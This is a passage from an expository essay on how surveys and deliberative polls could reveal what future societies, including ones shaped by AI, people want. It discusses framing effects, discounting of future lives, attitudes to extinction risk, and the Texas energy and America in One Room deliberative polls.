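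People's final judgments followed their ratings of the world without the application more closely than their ratings of the world with it. Mun and colleagues note that risk assessments of AI often leave out the world without the application. Someone rating a utopia must also be comparing it with something. A person who gives Leisure 3 out of 5 may have in mind life today, the future they otherwise expect, or the best world they can imagine. A two-day working week may be very attractive to someone who expects AI to take their job anyway, but not to someone who expects to keep a job they love. The Collective Intelligence Project avoided some of this ambiguity by having people choose between two societies where AI did most tasks, one with guaranteed jobs and the other with guaranteed incomes.

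When participants in *Particip-AI* thought of futures themselves, they mostly wanted AI to help with everyday life and society's problems, while most AI development focused on business. A researcher who wrote all the scenarios in advance could easily have missed this difference. But each participant judged an application of their own choosing, so their answers can't be counted as votes on the same options. The study also balanced its sample across five ethnic groups and two age groups, which brings in a wider range of views but doesn't make the percentages representative of the country.

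### Why people accept the parts and reject the whole

The single properties that scored so much better than Karnofsky's full utopias included an end to hunger, to violent conflict, and to discrimination by race or gender. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that they came with no tradeoffs. Almost everyone opposes hunger, but people disagree about taxes, borders and property, and a description of a whole society without hunger usually has to include some arrangement of all three.

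Whole futures also give people more to object to. Suppose a utopia has ten features, 90% of people like each one, and anyone who dislikes even one feature rejects the whole. If the dislikes are independent, about 35% of people (0.9¹⁰) will accept it. With twenty features, about 12% will. Real acceptance rates would be higher, because dislikes tend to cluster (someone who objects to one kind of government program often objects to others) and most people would forgive a flaw or two. Still, a writer who keeps adding popular features can easily end up with an unpopular utopia.

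The value of one feature can also depend on which others are present. In Walden Two, the combination of plenty of free time and a close community with counselors to help people follow its rules gave Karnofsky the impression that people were too scared to complain, though each feature sounds good on its own. A value function that adds up separate weights misses this interaction, even if every weight is accurate.

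A single property also leaves the rest of life unchanged, so a person who reads "no one goes hungry" can picture their own job, street and friends in a world without hunger. This is why Health is easier to like than Expansion. Karnofsky suspects that most people are conservative in the sense that they prefer to improve the world one step at a time. He says today's world would probably have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, though it is probably much better than theirs. A low score for a utopia therefore doesn't show that people would dislike living in it, and he attributes much of utopia's bad reputation to how hard it is to describe one.

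Surveys that ask people to choose or rank cannot detect this kind of general dislike, because some option always comes first. Community Well-being won in Australia, but a government can't tell from that alone whether the people who favored it were enthusiastic or just found it the least bad of the four. A researcher who wants to infer a societal objective should probably also collect ratings, and include the present, or the future that people expect, as one of the options.

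The popular properties could still serve as minimum conditions. A government could reject any plan that leaves people hungry, with nearly everyone's support. But Leisure, Health and Expansion could all meet that condition, so it would not help the government choose between them. To choose, the government needs to know what people would give up, and people disagree about that.

A government could ask people about small changes, make the most popular ones, and ask again once people have lived with them, rather than use their answers to set a final goal. Weights like those of Benjamin and colleagues suit this approach because they are only meant for small changes. People's answers would probably shift along the way, since in the group's 2025 study people's current levels of well-being helped predict what they wanted. Karnofsky also prefers gradual change to designing a utopia and building it.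 He argues that someone from 300 years ago would find much of the modern world horrifying, but might have felt fine about it after living through each step.

Gradual change can lead to a future that nobody would have chosen at the start, even if each step is popular. Some decisions, such as whether to build a superintelligence, also may not come in small steps or allow a second try.

Another option is to let each person choose their own future. Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different utopia, from today's world without its clearest evils to one of constant pleasure. People can arrange to come back and try another door, and anyone can design and add a new world. He finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the four worlds alone. It would settle the dispute between Ines and Paul, who could each live with the working week they prefer. But Karnofsky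 notes that some people want to get rid of economic inequality and others think it important to preserve it. Someone who objects to inequality anywhere would not be content to live in a world without it while it continued in others.

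## How wording and framing change the answers

Most of these surveys used only one wording for each future, so they could not measure how much the wording mattered. If Leisure beat Health in its original wording but lost when reworded to say that most adults "have no work five days a week", a planner would have to decide which result to believe.

Jeffrey's formula implies that a person should give two texts the same score if they can see that the texts are true in exactly the same worlds. A framing effect occurs when people score such texts differently. Researchers usually measure it by giving each version to a random half of a sample and comparing the results.

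Many studies of framing change more than the wording, though. Someone could alter the text for Leisure in any of these ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Same facts reworded | "Most adults have no work five days a week." |
| A fact made salient | "Before you answer, think about how people would fill their free days." |
| A new fact added | "Most people spend their free days with friends and family." |

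People would be clearly inconsistent only if the rewording changed their answers. The new fact rules out some of the worlds that fit the description, so Paul would be right to move Leisure above Health after reading it. The effect of a reminder is harder to judge. Someone who had forgotten about the free days may give a better answer once reminded, or may give them too much weight because the researcher mentioned them.

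In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic example of rewording a choice and getting different answers. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 of them and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. However, a reader could take "save 200" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions would not quite match.

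### How much people care about future lives

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households to find out how much people value future lives compared with present ones. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and the government could afford to save only one group. A follow-up question changed the number of future lives. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. Some respondents, 47%, preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 a century from now.

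Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 people different versions of a survey comparing present and future lives. The apparent preference for present lives depended dramatically on the question, and in many formats it disappeared. A societal objective based only on answers that strongly favor present lives would almost ignore the next century.

*How to measure discount rates?*, by Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, describes Frederick's comparison of seven question formats. People discounted future lives less when they filled in how many future lives would be as good as a given number today than when they chose between two programs. Frederick suspected that respondents take the choice as a hint, which the fill-in question doesn't give. A person offered a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later may conclude that they are supposed to count future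 lives for less, because "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question".

The format can also affect which considerations come to mind. In *Discounting Human Lives*, an earlier report on their surveys, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991) asked people who had chosen the present program twice why they did so. In Maryland, 47% of them indicated that society would save the future lives some other way. In a poll around Washington, about 44% chose the present program whether the alternative would save 1,000 or 15,000 people in 50 years' time.

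Many of these respondents may have cared about future people as much as anyone, but they didn't accept the premise that those people would die without the program. This mixture of belief and value, which also separated Ines from Paul, makes a large difference to the estimates. With all respondents included, the yearly discount rate (how much less a life counts for each year of delay) was 8.7% at the start and fell to 1.7% after a century. When Cropper and colleagues left out those who expected some other rescue, it started at 7% and fell to zero.

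Their questions were deliberately abstract because, in early tests, mentioning real programs such as toxic waste cleanups had drawn people's attention away from the number and timing of the lives. Without such details, though, respondents have to decide for themselves what the future will be like, including how good its medicine will be.

A British survey of nearly 10,000 people found more concern for future generations. In *Do people favour policies that protect future generations*, respondents chose among three policies for saving lives and three for preventing flood damage. The policies divided the benefits differently among the respondents' own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation. This result and the American one could both be right, since people may care more about their grandchildren's generation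 than about strangers a century away. But a government that saw only one of these surveys could easily misjudge how much its citizens care about the future.

Questions about money show what happens when the format changes and the subject stays the same. Hardisty and colleagues asked people to compare a $300 rebate now with a larger one later. The median discount rates imply that $300 now was worth as much as the following amounts in a year:

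| Format | Equivalent amount in a year |
|---|---|
| Filling in a blank | $522 |
| Choosing from a fixed list | $777 |
| Choosing between amounts that a computer adjusts after each answer | $1,065 |

These figures come from the formula A = 300 × (1 + k × D), where A is the later amount, D is the delay in years and k is the median discount rate for each format. The order of a list also affected people's answers in earlier experiments that the team cites. People were more willing to wait when the amounts ran from high to low.

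### Reminders and new facts about extinction

A question about human extinction shows how much reminders and added facts can matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and adapted Parfit's question for most of them. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

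Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will probably say that the difference between no catastrophe and 80% is greater. Someone who thinks mainly about the loss of humanity's future may pick the other one, and Schubert and colleagues describe such people as finding extinction uniquely bad. The share who did so depended heavily on the version they read:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
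| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A utopia follows if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Each of these versions changes the scenario as well as the wording. The versions about zebras and sterility describe different events. The utopian version adds that people will live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, provided humanity survives. It also adds that humanity will recover if 80% of people die, whereas participants given the plain version had to guess whether it would.

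That guess can decide the answer. Suppose that someone values the loss of 80% of people at −80, the loss of everyone at −100 and humanity's long future at F. If they think the chance of recovery is r, the two differences are:

No catastrophe compared with 80% dead: 80 + (1 − r) × F

80% dead compared with everyone dead: 20 + r × F

If r is 50%, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead is greater by 60, however large F is. Someone who believes recovery is that likely could value humanity's future above everything else and still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad. If recovery is certain, the difference between 80% dead and extinction is greater as soon as F exceeds 60. Some people who answered differently in the utopian version may therefore have had the same values as those who read the plain one, and differed only in what they expected to happen after the catastrophe.

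The reminder is a better test of salience. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it survived, that it might recover even if most people died, and that extinction would leave no future. Most adults could work this out themselves, yet the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to neglect long-term consequences, and that answers to the plain question may not be their considered views. That is plausible, but none of the five versions included a reminder to think about the victims and their families. If such a reminder had moved answers the other way, it would be less clear which version came closest to people's considered views.

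In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the study, Schubert suggests that small changes to a question may have especially large effects on this subject, because the questions are hard and most people have hardly thought about them. The answers of people who had thought about them a great deal did differ less between versions. Among those who considered reducing the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophes the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the utopian one. But there were only 65 of them, and people who already found extinction uniquely bad were probably more likely to take up the cause.

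Answers can depend just as much on whether people see an issue alone or beside others. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

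Different people answered these two questions, but many in the first group also contradicted themselves. They estimated how likely extinction was, and said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to deserve the highest priority. For 71% of them, the estimate was below the threshold they had set. Since 63% had agreed that preventing extinction should be the highest priority, at least 34% must have agreed despite giving an estimate below their own threshold. A planner would put preventing extinction first if they used only the agree-or-disagree question, but not if they used only the probabilities.

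### Different attitudes to inequality

Sometimes people's answers differ between contexts because the model behind the questions is too simple. Economists often use a single number, called inequality aversion, to describe how much extra weight society should give to people who have less. If one group has half as much of something as another, a small gain for the poorer group counts 2^η times as much as the same gain for the richer group, where η is inequality aversion. If η is zero, both gains count equally.

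Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, estimated this number from 363 people's choices between projects to improve clean air, forests or soil. They repeated the experiment with another 183 people. The estimate depended on who was being compared with whom:

| Comparison | Inequality aversion | Weight of a gain for those with half as much |
|---|---|---|
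| People living at the same time | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Present and future, with the environment getting worse | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Present and future, with the environment getting better | 1.4 | 2.6 |

This matters for planning because a standard formula, the Ramsey rule, uses the same number to decide how much the future counts:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly rate of improvement, and δ is any preference for having things sooner. Suppose the environment improves by 1% a year and δ is zero. With η at 1.4, a benefit in 50 years has about half the weight of the same benefit today. With η at 2.9, it has less than a quarter. A researcher who asked only about inequality between people today and used the answer in the formula would give future people less than half the weight that respondents gave them when asked about the future directly.

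The respondents may have been consistent. They may think it unjust for one region to have filthy air while another has clean air, but see no similar injustice in later generations having cleaner air than earlier ones. Venmans and Groom point out that people on the political left may strongly oppose inequality today and still object to the high discount rate that the formula would then require. They conclude that their results count against using a single Ramsey rule for everything.

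It is harder to say the same of their finding that people were more averse to inequality when the questions were about losses than when they were about gains. Some may think losing clean air is worse than missing out on an equal improvement, and a planner could respect that value. But if a researcher can describe the same policy as a gain or a loss by choosing a different starting point, the result again depends on the researcher's choice.

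### Futures that are easier to picture

One description may be much easier to picture than another, even when both are equally long and neutrally worded. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, whether or not they thought either was likely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

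The students described the bad futures easily, often with the help of films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One student felt influenced by *Terminator* without having seen it. The students mostly described the good futures briefly and in abstract terms, such as better healthcare or more safety. When they did go into detail, they often described something close to the present, such as a smart home or a robot that does the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures rather than an unwillingness to imagine them.

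The films respondents know could affect a scenario survey even if the researcher writes every description with equal care. In the description of Leisure, machines do most of the remaining work. A respondent may immediately think, as one of the students did, of *WALL-E*, in which people have nothing useful left to do. Fewer films would help them imagine a town where people work on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and are happy the rest of the week. The abstract utopias in Karnofsky's survey probably had the same disadvantage.

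Vivid bad futures may not lower people's ratings, though. Most of the students thought such films were exaggerated, and many thought the worst outcomes were one or two centuries away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. Vicsek and Pinter note that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. The study covered only 60 students from one city, so it can't show how common these reactions are. Researchers could ask respondents how easily they pictured each future, and check whether those who pictured a good future more easily also rated it higher.

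Vicsek and Pinter discuss backcasting as one remedy. A group first agrees on a future it wants, then works out the steps that would lead there. This may give people a more detailed good future to consider, but the group's own tastes will shape the details.

Reading a short text about AI can change how people answer questions about it. In a pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 people in Britain read either an "optimistic" text, in which experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than people, or a "pessimistic" one, in which experts say it won't in the near future. On a seven-point scale, those who read the optimistic text trusted AI more (3.8 compared with 3.3) and also thought it more dangerous (5.1 compared with 4.1).

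In another pilot, 374 people read about an invented system called OmegaAI. Half of the texts described it finding a promising vaccine in minutes, and half described it giving answers that made almost no biological sense. As in the earlier pilot, readers trusted the more capable AI more, at 4.6 compared with 3.1. Readers in the earlier pilot also rated the more capable AI as more dangerous, but with the vaccine example, its average danger rating was slightly lower.

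Myers and Everett compared texts that present different facts, so they were not strictly measuring a framing effect. Their results still matter to anyone writing descriptions of futures. A sentence about what the machines in Leisure can do might be accurate whether it mentions vaccines or weapons, but readers may well score the two versions differently.

### Whether there is a preference to find

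Inferring a goal from people's answers assumes that they had a preference before anyone asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did much to cast doubt on this assumption. In experiments published in 1971, people compared a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but then asked a higher price to sell the risky one. People seem to focus more on the chance of winning when they choose, and to start from the size of the prize when they set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind.

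If this is true of preferences about whole futures, a researcher who asks about Leisure and Health helps create the preference they report. Asking more people would not help, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what this questionnaire produces. Futures also seem a likely subject for constructed preferences, because hardly anyone has had to choose between a two-day working week and the settlement of Mars, whereas people choose between bets, or between prices in a shop, often enough to notice when their choices conflict.

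For discount rates, Hardisty and colleagues found that formats based on choices predicted behavior such as smoking better than filling in a blank did, so someone who wants to predict behavior can prefer those formats. Described futures can't be tested this way, because nobody can observe people choosing a society. Predictive accuracy also wouldn't settle which format a government should use to set a goal, since a measure that correctly predicts who will smoke may be recording an impatience that smokers regret.

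Some of the variation may be reasonable, though, because people learn from questions. If a government survey offers a choice between saving lives now and saving more lives later, respondents may sensibly infer that experts see a real conflict between the two. A text that emphasizes deaths may suggest that the writer considers the situation serious. Because of such cues, someone with stable values can answer differently from one version to the next. A researcher can reduce the cues by explaining why the survey includes each option and telling respondents that other versions exist.

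The researcher can also use several wordings and average the results. Suppose that 58% of people prefer Leisure to Health when told that adults work two days a week, and 46% when told that adults have no work five days a week. The average is 52%, a narrow win for Leisure. But if three wordings resembled the first and one resembled the second, Leisure would get 55%. With the proportions reversed, it would get 49% and lose. Averaging works well if wordings shift answers by small amounts in random directions. If they change which future wins, the average mostly depends on which wordings the researcher thought of.

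A more cautious approach is to accept only the verdicts that hold under every reasonable wording. Roser (2026) applies this to attitudes to AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an Our World in Data article comparing five surveys of random samples of American adults. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose a middle answer. In the Quinnipiac University survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good. The questions differ in content as well as wording, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

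So people do have some stable attitude toward AI and aren't simply making up their views on the spot. It is much less clear how negative they are, because negative answers outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Anyone who fitted a value function to these answers would get very different numbers from the two surveys. A planner also couldn't learn from the answers which future, with AI or without it, the worried majority would prefer.

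Some priorities also stay the same when other answers change. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. They then asked all participants the same question about human extinction. The median answer was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among those who had not. But both groups divided resources almost identically between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, ten to fifteen minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities against consequences didn't change people's priorities either.

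These priorities may be less stable than they seem. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favor preventing extinction, participants who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment two months later. Both experiments recruited American participants through the same online service. Unless the researchers scored the answers differently, something else about the questionnaires or the participants moved the average across the midpoint.

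If people construct their preferences as they answer, a survey could also help them do this better, which is one reason to try discussion and balanced briefings. Without those, it seems safest to trust how people rank outcomes more than how far apart they place them. In the British and American samples of Schubert and colleagues, between 78% and 92% of participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, whichever version they read. A government wouldn't need a survey to learn this ranking, but it might need one to decide how to divide its money between preventing disasters that would kill most people and preventing those that would kill everyone. On that question, the majority changed sides between the plain version and the utopian one.

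## Deliberative polls

Respondents in a scenario survey usually have a few minutes to judge futures they have hardly thought about. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people think once they have had time, information and discussion. Most deliberative polls deal with policies, but a series in Texas in the 1990s asked electricity customers how their region should get its power in years to come, which is closer to choosing a future.

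The organizers first survey a random sample, as in an ordinary poll. They then invite the respondents to an event, usually over a weekend, and often pay them to come. Before the event, participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. A committee of people with opposing views has checked the briefing for balance.

At the event, the organizers randomly divide participants into small groups, each with a trained moderator. The groups discuss the options and agree on questions to ask panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants privately answer the original questionnaire again. They never vote as a group or try to reach a consensus. Ideally, a control group also answers the questionnaire both times, without the briefing or the event, so the organizers can separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news.

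Fishkin's Center for Deliberative Democracy argues that ordinary polls mostly pick up impressions of headlines, because people have little reason to study an issue when their own opinion hardly affects the result. The center's *Energy Choices* (2010) says that the changes in opinion during a deliberative poll represent the conclusions the public would reach if people could become better informed and more engaged. Nobody can check this directly, since no country has ever put its whole population through a deliberative poll, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether participants resemble the public and whether different events give similar results.

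If the claim is right, a deliberative poll could help with the disagreement between Ines and Paul. Both would read the same studies of how people spend extra free time and could question the same experts, so their estimates of how likely Leisure is to be sociable might move closer together. If the evidence was discouraging, Ines might move Leisure below Health herself, without a government having to correct her ranking.

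### Energy choices in Texas

Texas required electric utilities to consult the public before seeking permission to build or acquire new energy sources. According to The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013), deliberative polls became part of this planning process. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane explain in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (1999) that utilities had already tried focus groups, whose members knew little about electricity, and open meetings, which mainly attracted people with a lot at stake. Between 1996 and 1998, eight utilities held deliberative polls instead.

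Each utility interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 customers by telephone, and around 200 came to its event. Participants received $50 for agreeing to attend and another $100 to $150 for attending. The committees behind the briefings included representatives of consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users.

In the first three polls, customers gave priorities to four ways of meeting future demand. These were their average scores on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean a higher priority:

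| Option | Corpus Christi, before → after | Abilene, before → after | Shreveport, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build renewable plants | 2.57 → 2.43 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 2.60 → 2.64 |
| Reduce need through efficiency | 1.89 → 2.90 | 1.86 → 2.60 | 1.97 → 3.10 |
| Build fossil-fuel plants | 1.81 → 2.60 | 1.69 → 2.12 | 1.67 → 2.06 |
| Import power | 1.53 → 1.67 | 1.50 → 2.27 | 1.33 → 1.89 |

Renewable energy started as the top priority in all three places. After the events, efficiency came first in Corpus Christi and Shreveport, and in Corpus Christi renewables fell to third place, behind fossil fuels. Luskin and colleagues think that many participants arrived with unrealistic ideas of what wind and solar power could do at the time, and learned that relying heavily on them would be expensive and perhaps unreliable.

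Across the eight polls, the share of participants who would pay extra for renewable energy also rose, from 52% to 84%. UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998) reports that the share who wanted their utility to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%. Most Houston participants would pay nothing extra for it before the event, but afterwards most would pay at least $6.50 a month. These results are compatible, because someone can want more wind power than there is now without wanting it to be the main source.

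Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, warn that people usually spend less than they say they will, so the amounts they state are better evidence of which options they prefer than of what they would pay. They also found that participants' choices between energy options changed more than their values did. We would expect this if the deliberative polls mainly corrected people's beliefs.

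But it can be hard to tell whether these answers reflect values or beliefs. In the first three polls, the average importance people gave to using the cheapest fuel fell from about 8.7 to 7.4 out of 10. They may have come to care less about cost, or learned that a cheap fuel can become expensive later.

The Texas polls had no control groups, although Luskin and colleagues know of no major electricity news at the time that could explain the changes. The first survey was by telephone and the second on paper, which could also have affected the answers. On average, only 7.7% of the people whom the utilities tried to interview attended an event. Attendees differed significantly from the other interviewees on just 6% of policy questions, about as many as one would expect by chance, but this comparison can't include people who refused the first interview.

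State regulators served on expert panels at most of the events. Lehr and colleagues think hearing ordinary customers discuss difficult tradeoffs affected officials more than the figures did. Pat Wood, who chaired the state's utility commission, later said, "I was not Mr. Tree Hugger", and the Texas Tribune traces his "renewable-energy epiphany" to the polls.

The utilities began to include renewable energy in their plans, generally charging all customers for it, and several tested programs that let customers volunteer to pay more for it. In 1999, the state legislature required for-profit electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, companies had added more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity, most of it wind power.

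Lehr and colleagues credit this partly to the polls and partly to Texas's plentiful wind, improving technology, and bids for new renewable projects that were competitive with fossil-fuel plants. The link between what customers said and what Texas built is also looser than it may seem. Texas built wind farms, but efficiency, rather than renewables, gained most as customers' first choice.

### America in One Room

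*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a later deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times.

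The researchers concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided Democrats and Republicans. Support for some of them changed a great deal:

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Resettle fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
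| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group hardly changed its views. Compared with the control group, the two parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. They moved slightly further apart on a few others, including the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans on a 100-point scale.

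Someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inward, so some of the convergence could happen even if people just answered a little randomly each time. Comparing participants with the control group accounts for this. On all 26 proposals, Democrats and Republicans who started at opposite ends of the scale moved significantly closer together than their counterparts in the control group.

Discussion seems to have been important to the process. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that separated information from discussion and found little or no change among people who received only the information. A planner probably couldn't get the same results by attaching a longer briefing to an ordinary survey.

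### Deliberative polls about AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes another poll, which asked 550 people in the United States and India about privacy and wearable AI devices. DoorDash and Microsoft have joined a forum the lab convenes on public attitudes toward AI agents.

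Learning about specific uses of AI may change what people think of it. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford center that houses the lab, summarizes an experiment with a control group by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues. After participants learned about concrete cases, they were more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions studied. Paul might likewise feel better about the machines in Leisure if he knew what they did, although other cases could easily have the opposite effect.

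All of these events dealt with particular uses of AI. A poll on Leisure would have to cover all of social life, and the organizers would have more trouble finding experts. An engineer in 1996 could tell customers what a wind farm cost, but nobody has studied a country where most adults work two days a week. The experts would have to argue from retirement, unemployment and part-time work, and participants would have to judge how far each comparison applied.

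### Whether discussion makes answers more consistent

In an experiment published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman tested whether discussion reduces framing effects. He gave people choices like the one about saving 200 lives or letting 400 people die. Some participants answered alone, and others discussed the problem in small groups first. The framing effect largely disappeared in groups whose members had read different versions, and also when people read both versions without any discussion. Discussion reduced the effect much less in groups whose members had all read the same version.

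Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found something similar in an experiment published a year earlier. Participants read one of two articles about limits on campaign spending, which emphasized either free speech or the influence of special interests. The framing effect persisted when participants talked with people who had read the same article, but disappeared when the group included people who had read the other one.

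These experiments suggest that people need to encounter a competing frame, and that discussion helps mainly when somebody brings one. Participants in a deliberative poll all receive the same briefing, so any competing frame has to come from the briefing or the participants. If the briefing for Leisure says only that most adults "work two days a week", a group may never consider that those adults have no work on the other five. Organizers could test for this by giving half the groups one wording and half the other, then checking whether their final answers still differ.

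Discussion can also bring a population's rankings closer to being single-peaked, which means that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favorite in either direction. The rankings of the 100 invented respondents fit the line Leisure, Health, Expansion. For example, those who like Expansion best put Health second and Leisure third. Someone who ranked Leisure first, Expansion second and Health third would not fit, because they would prefer Expansion to Health even though Health is closer to Leisure on the line.

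The economist Duncan Black showed that if all rankings fit one line, the favorite of the person in the middle beats or ties with every other option in a pairwise vote, and majority preferences can't form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). Of the 100 respondents, 35 like Leisure best, 25 Health and 40 Expansion, so the people in the middle favor Health. It beats Leisure by 65 to 35 and Expansion by 60 to 40.

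Real rankings rarely all fit one line, so in a study published in 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line. A ranking of three options fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. Suppose that before a discussion, 30 of 100 people rank Health last, 35 rank Leisure last and 35 rank Expansion last. The best line has Health in the middle and fits 70 people. If only 10 people rank Health last after the discussion, that line fits 90, even if people disagree as much as before about which future is best.

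List and colleagues compared rankings from before and after deliberative polls and found that this share tended to rise. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who had learned more. Participants did not generally come to agree on which option was best. Since few people have compared Leisure with Expansion before, discussion might help more with futures than with familiar political issues.

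The briefing may explain part of the effect. If a document presents options from the least technology to the most, readers may start to think of them in that order. Their rankings would then be easier for a planner to combine, but the organizers would have helped to create that order.

### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes a briefing frames the choice by deciding which options and arguments to include. The four options in the first Texas polls did not include a nuclear plant, so customers couldn't give one priority however much they learned. A briefing is also easiest to balance when the opposing sides already exist. Oil companies and environmentalists could argue over the text of the electricity briefing, but people who would hate living in Leisure have no lobby to represent them on the committee.

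The eight Texas polls offer some evidence that a particular briefing or speaker doesn't determine the result. Each utility had its own committee, and the polls also differed in their questions, length and speakers. Of the 231 experts on the panels, more than half spoke at only one event and none spoke at all eight. Yet Luskin and colleagues found similar changes from poll to poll. In the first three polls, which shared many questions, no item moved significantly in one direction in one poll and significantly in the other direction in another.

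Although all eight polls had similar results, the committees may have shared a blind spot, since they represented much the same interests in the same state within about two years. A better test would be to have two committees that differ greatly from each other brief separate groups about the same futures. If both groups ranked the futures similarly, that would be stronger evidence that the public as a whole would too.

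### Polarization and dominant speakers

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often moves groups further in the direction they already leaned. According to Fishkin and colleagues, he identifies two causes. A group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and its members adjust their views to match those of the people around them.

Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this by having people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, and the Colorado Springs groups mostly became more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with each other.

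Several features of deliberative polls should weaken these effects. Random assignment mixes people with different views, the briefing and the moderator introduce arguments that a group might not think of, and participants answer in private. The two parties converged in Dallas, which suggests that these features work, at least for divisions between parties.

But the participants taken as a whole still moved further in the direction they already leaned on most issues. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

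| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

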